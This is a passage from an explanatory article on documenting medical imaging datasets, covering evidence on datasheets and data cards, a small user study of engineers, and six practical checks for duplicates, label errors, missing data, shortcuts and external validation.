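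Consistency between related entries, such as a recorded biopsy and its results, scored only 66% and 59% for the same two groups of records. Tsave and colleagues think this was because the checking tool that hospitals used did not cover consistency. The scores did improve the data, but people mostly fixed the problems the tool flagged. These scores also measured the data themselves, whereas a team can raise a documentation score by rewriting a web page without changing any records.

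### What documentation does for creators and readers

Despite these limits, defenders of checklists can argue that the questions change how creators work. The best evidence comes from Google's data cards, which led one team to investigate why so many of its age labels were "unknown" and another to reconsider its design. These cases show how documentation can help, but both come from the company that developed the format, and neither included a comparison team working without cards.

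The other claimed benefit is for readers. One of Gebru and colleagues' original aims was to help people choose suitable datasets. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice problems, a necessary step towards that aim.

Her 23 participants were machine learning engineers and students. She asked them to plan a face recognition system that would identify thieves in jewellery shops, and gave them a sample of photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All 23 described their thoughts aloud for about 25 minutes and then answered questions, the last of which was about ethics.

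| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to that question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised a problem had not read the datasheet. The results favour datasheets, but the groups were small. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least as large as 7 of 11 against 4 of 12 would occur by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.22).

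Some of the participants' remarks are more informative than the totals. One participant, who read the whole datasheet, jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task until reaching the question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". This supports the argument that an admitted gap is useful information. Another participant was somewhat reassured that a datasheet existed, because it suggested that people had already discussed the concerns. That participant still read it critically, but a busier one might not.

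The experiment does not show that datasheets lead to better choices. Participants had only one dataset, so they could not choose a more suitable one, and they spent more of the session exploring the problem than deciding what to do. The experiment also took place in July 2020, during protests about race and policing, which may have made them unusually likely to notice bias in face recognition. A similar trial with hospital data could give developers two datasets, one with a hidden flaw described in its datasheet, and count how many pick the better one.

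### Six checks on the data

The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. A serious failure early on can save the cost of the rest.

| Check | Documentation items it tests | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the published figures | Numbers of patients and records, age, sex, version | The files and a short program |
| Look for duplicates and shared patients | Source datasets, recommended training and test sets | Patient numbers or image hashes |
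| Re-read a sample of labels | Labelling method, definitions, agreement | Qualified readers |
| Compare missing data by group | Amount, pattern and causes of missing data | Group, site and label for each record |
| Look for shortcuts | Machines, sites, collection process, annotators' knowledge | A trained model and some simple comparisons |
| Test on outside data | Suitable uses, representativeness | An independent dataset |

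None of these checks can show what patients agreed to, who funded the work or which patients a clinic turned away. For that, an assessor needs the consent form, the ethics approval and the recruitment records. If the data are restricted, the hospital that holds them can run the first four checks and share only the totals.

#### Recompute the published figures

A reviewer can start by checking every number in the documentation that the files should reproduce, including totals, averages and group sizes. If one does not match, the reviewer can check whether the documentation describes another version of the dataset before concluding that it is wrong. The reviewer can then look for impossible values and unexpected formats. In the INCISIVE project, only 62% to 75% of the entered values met the project's rules, depending on the cancer type and project stage.

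Any claim that the data are anonymous is also worth checking. Software that removes names from a file's header may miss a name in the image itself. Tsave and colleagues ran a program to find images with text in the pixels and reviewed a random sample by eye to see whether the program worked.

#### Look for duplicates and shared patients

If the dataset has patient numbers, count the patients who appear in both the training and test sets. The answer should be zero.

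The next step is to compare the images themselves. Tsave and colleagues searched each patient's folder for repeated images and then compared different patients' folders, since a clinician might have filed the same scan under two people. They limited this to types of scan with few images, such as mammograms, because it took so much computing. Perceptual hashes need less computing and also allow comparison with public datasets. Someone should check the near matches as well as the flagged pairs, because Kirchhoff and colleagues found many real duplicates among the near matches.

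Comparing file hashes will not detect that two different scans, taken a year apart, belong to the same person. Without patient identifiers, the independence of the test set remains unproven, and the assessment should record this.

#### Re-read a sample of labels

A data check should use randomly chosen records, with extra ones from rare diagnoses and small patient groups. At least two qualified people should read them without seeing the original labels or each other's answers. An expert who only reviews existing labels may let errors through, as happened with the DataRubrics annotations.

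The larger the sample, the more precisely it estimates the error rate. If readers find 10 errors in 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 9%. If they find none in 100, the true rate could still be about 3%.

When a second reading disagrees with a label, the label isn't always wrong. Experts agree only modestly when they sort tibia fractures into the six types from a single x-ray, so a second reading of the same x-ray might be no better than the first. Comparing the labels with stronger evidence, such as a CT scan or a biopsy, is more informative.

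Automatic checks on annotation files cannot replace looking at the scans. In INCISIVE, 99.5% of the prostate annotation files matched the dimensions of their scans, but 95% of the prostate files were empty. An empty file may be correct, since some scans have no tumour to outline, but only a person who looks at the scan can confirm it. Only 33.4% of the breast cancer files matched, but users can realign the outlines using coordinates in the files.

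#### Compare missing data by group

In PlaTiF, CT images are missing for 19% of patients overall, but the rate is 2% among patients with any of the six fracture types and 59% among the others. A check for missing data should therefore compare rates by label as well as by age, sex, ethnicity and hospital.

In the INCISIVE repository, some hospitals recorded no tumour grade, and grade was almost entirely missing for lung cancer. If those hospitals also treated sicker patients, a model could learn to associate a missing grade with severe disease. A reader could not detect this from the repository's completeness scores, which ranged from 36% to 68%. The scores also depend partly on the scoring rules, which required scans from after the diagnosis even though many patients had not yet had a follow-up.

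If the pattern is uneven, the next step is to compare it with the explanation in the documentation. For example, it would be wrong to describe PlaTiF's CT images as "missing completely at random", which means that the gaps are unrelated to anything about the patients, including their labels.

#### Look for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that helps a model predict the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and pen marks beside suspicious moles. The living review of medical imaging datasets in Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) is a good place to look for problems that researchers have already found.

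The easiest test is to train a model on everything except the content of the images, as Na and Ahn did. If this model performs as well as the image model, the image model's score is not good evidence that it can read the images.

They also tested which part of the x-ray their network used to tell the six fracture types apart. When they kept the tibia and erased everything else, the score was 0.367, higher than the 0.297 for the whole x-ray, so the most useful information was in the broken bone. With only the tibia erased, a network still scored 0.257, keeping about half of the original network's advantage over guessing. A researcher who had run only this second test would have concluded that the network hardly needed the bone.

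The outline of the bone was also informative. A simple model that received only a coarse version of the outline, with no x-ray, scored 0.213. The person who drew the outline knew the diagnosis, and its shape reflected some of that knowledge. Documentation should therefore record whether annotators knew the diagnosis, and users of a dataset with expert outlines should test what a model can learn from the outlines alone. Na and Ahn report that such tests take minutes once the main model exists.

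#### Test on outside data

All of the PlaTiF results come from 186 patients at one centre, so they cannot show how a model would perform elsewhere. Testing this requires patients from another hospital, ideally with different machines and a different mix of patients. If no such dataset is available, a team with data from several hospitals can train on all but one hospital and test on that one, repeating this for each hospital. This is weaker evidence because hospitals in the same project usually share a protocol.

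The outside data should go through the duplicate check first, because a dataset with a different name may contain the same patients. The labels must also mean the same thing in both datasets. If one hospital diagnosed fractures from CT scans and another from x-rays, a model could appear to fail only because the definitions differ.

Older scanners, sicker patients or inconsistent labels could each cause a poor result, and the result alone does not show which is responsible. To narrow down the cause, the team can compare the two datasets' documentation and then retest on patients whose data differ in only one of these respects.
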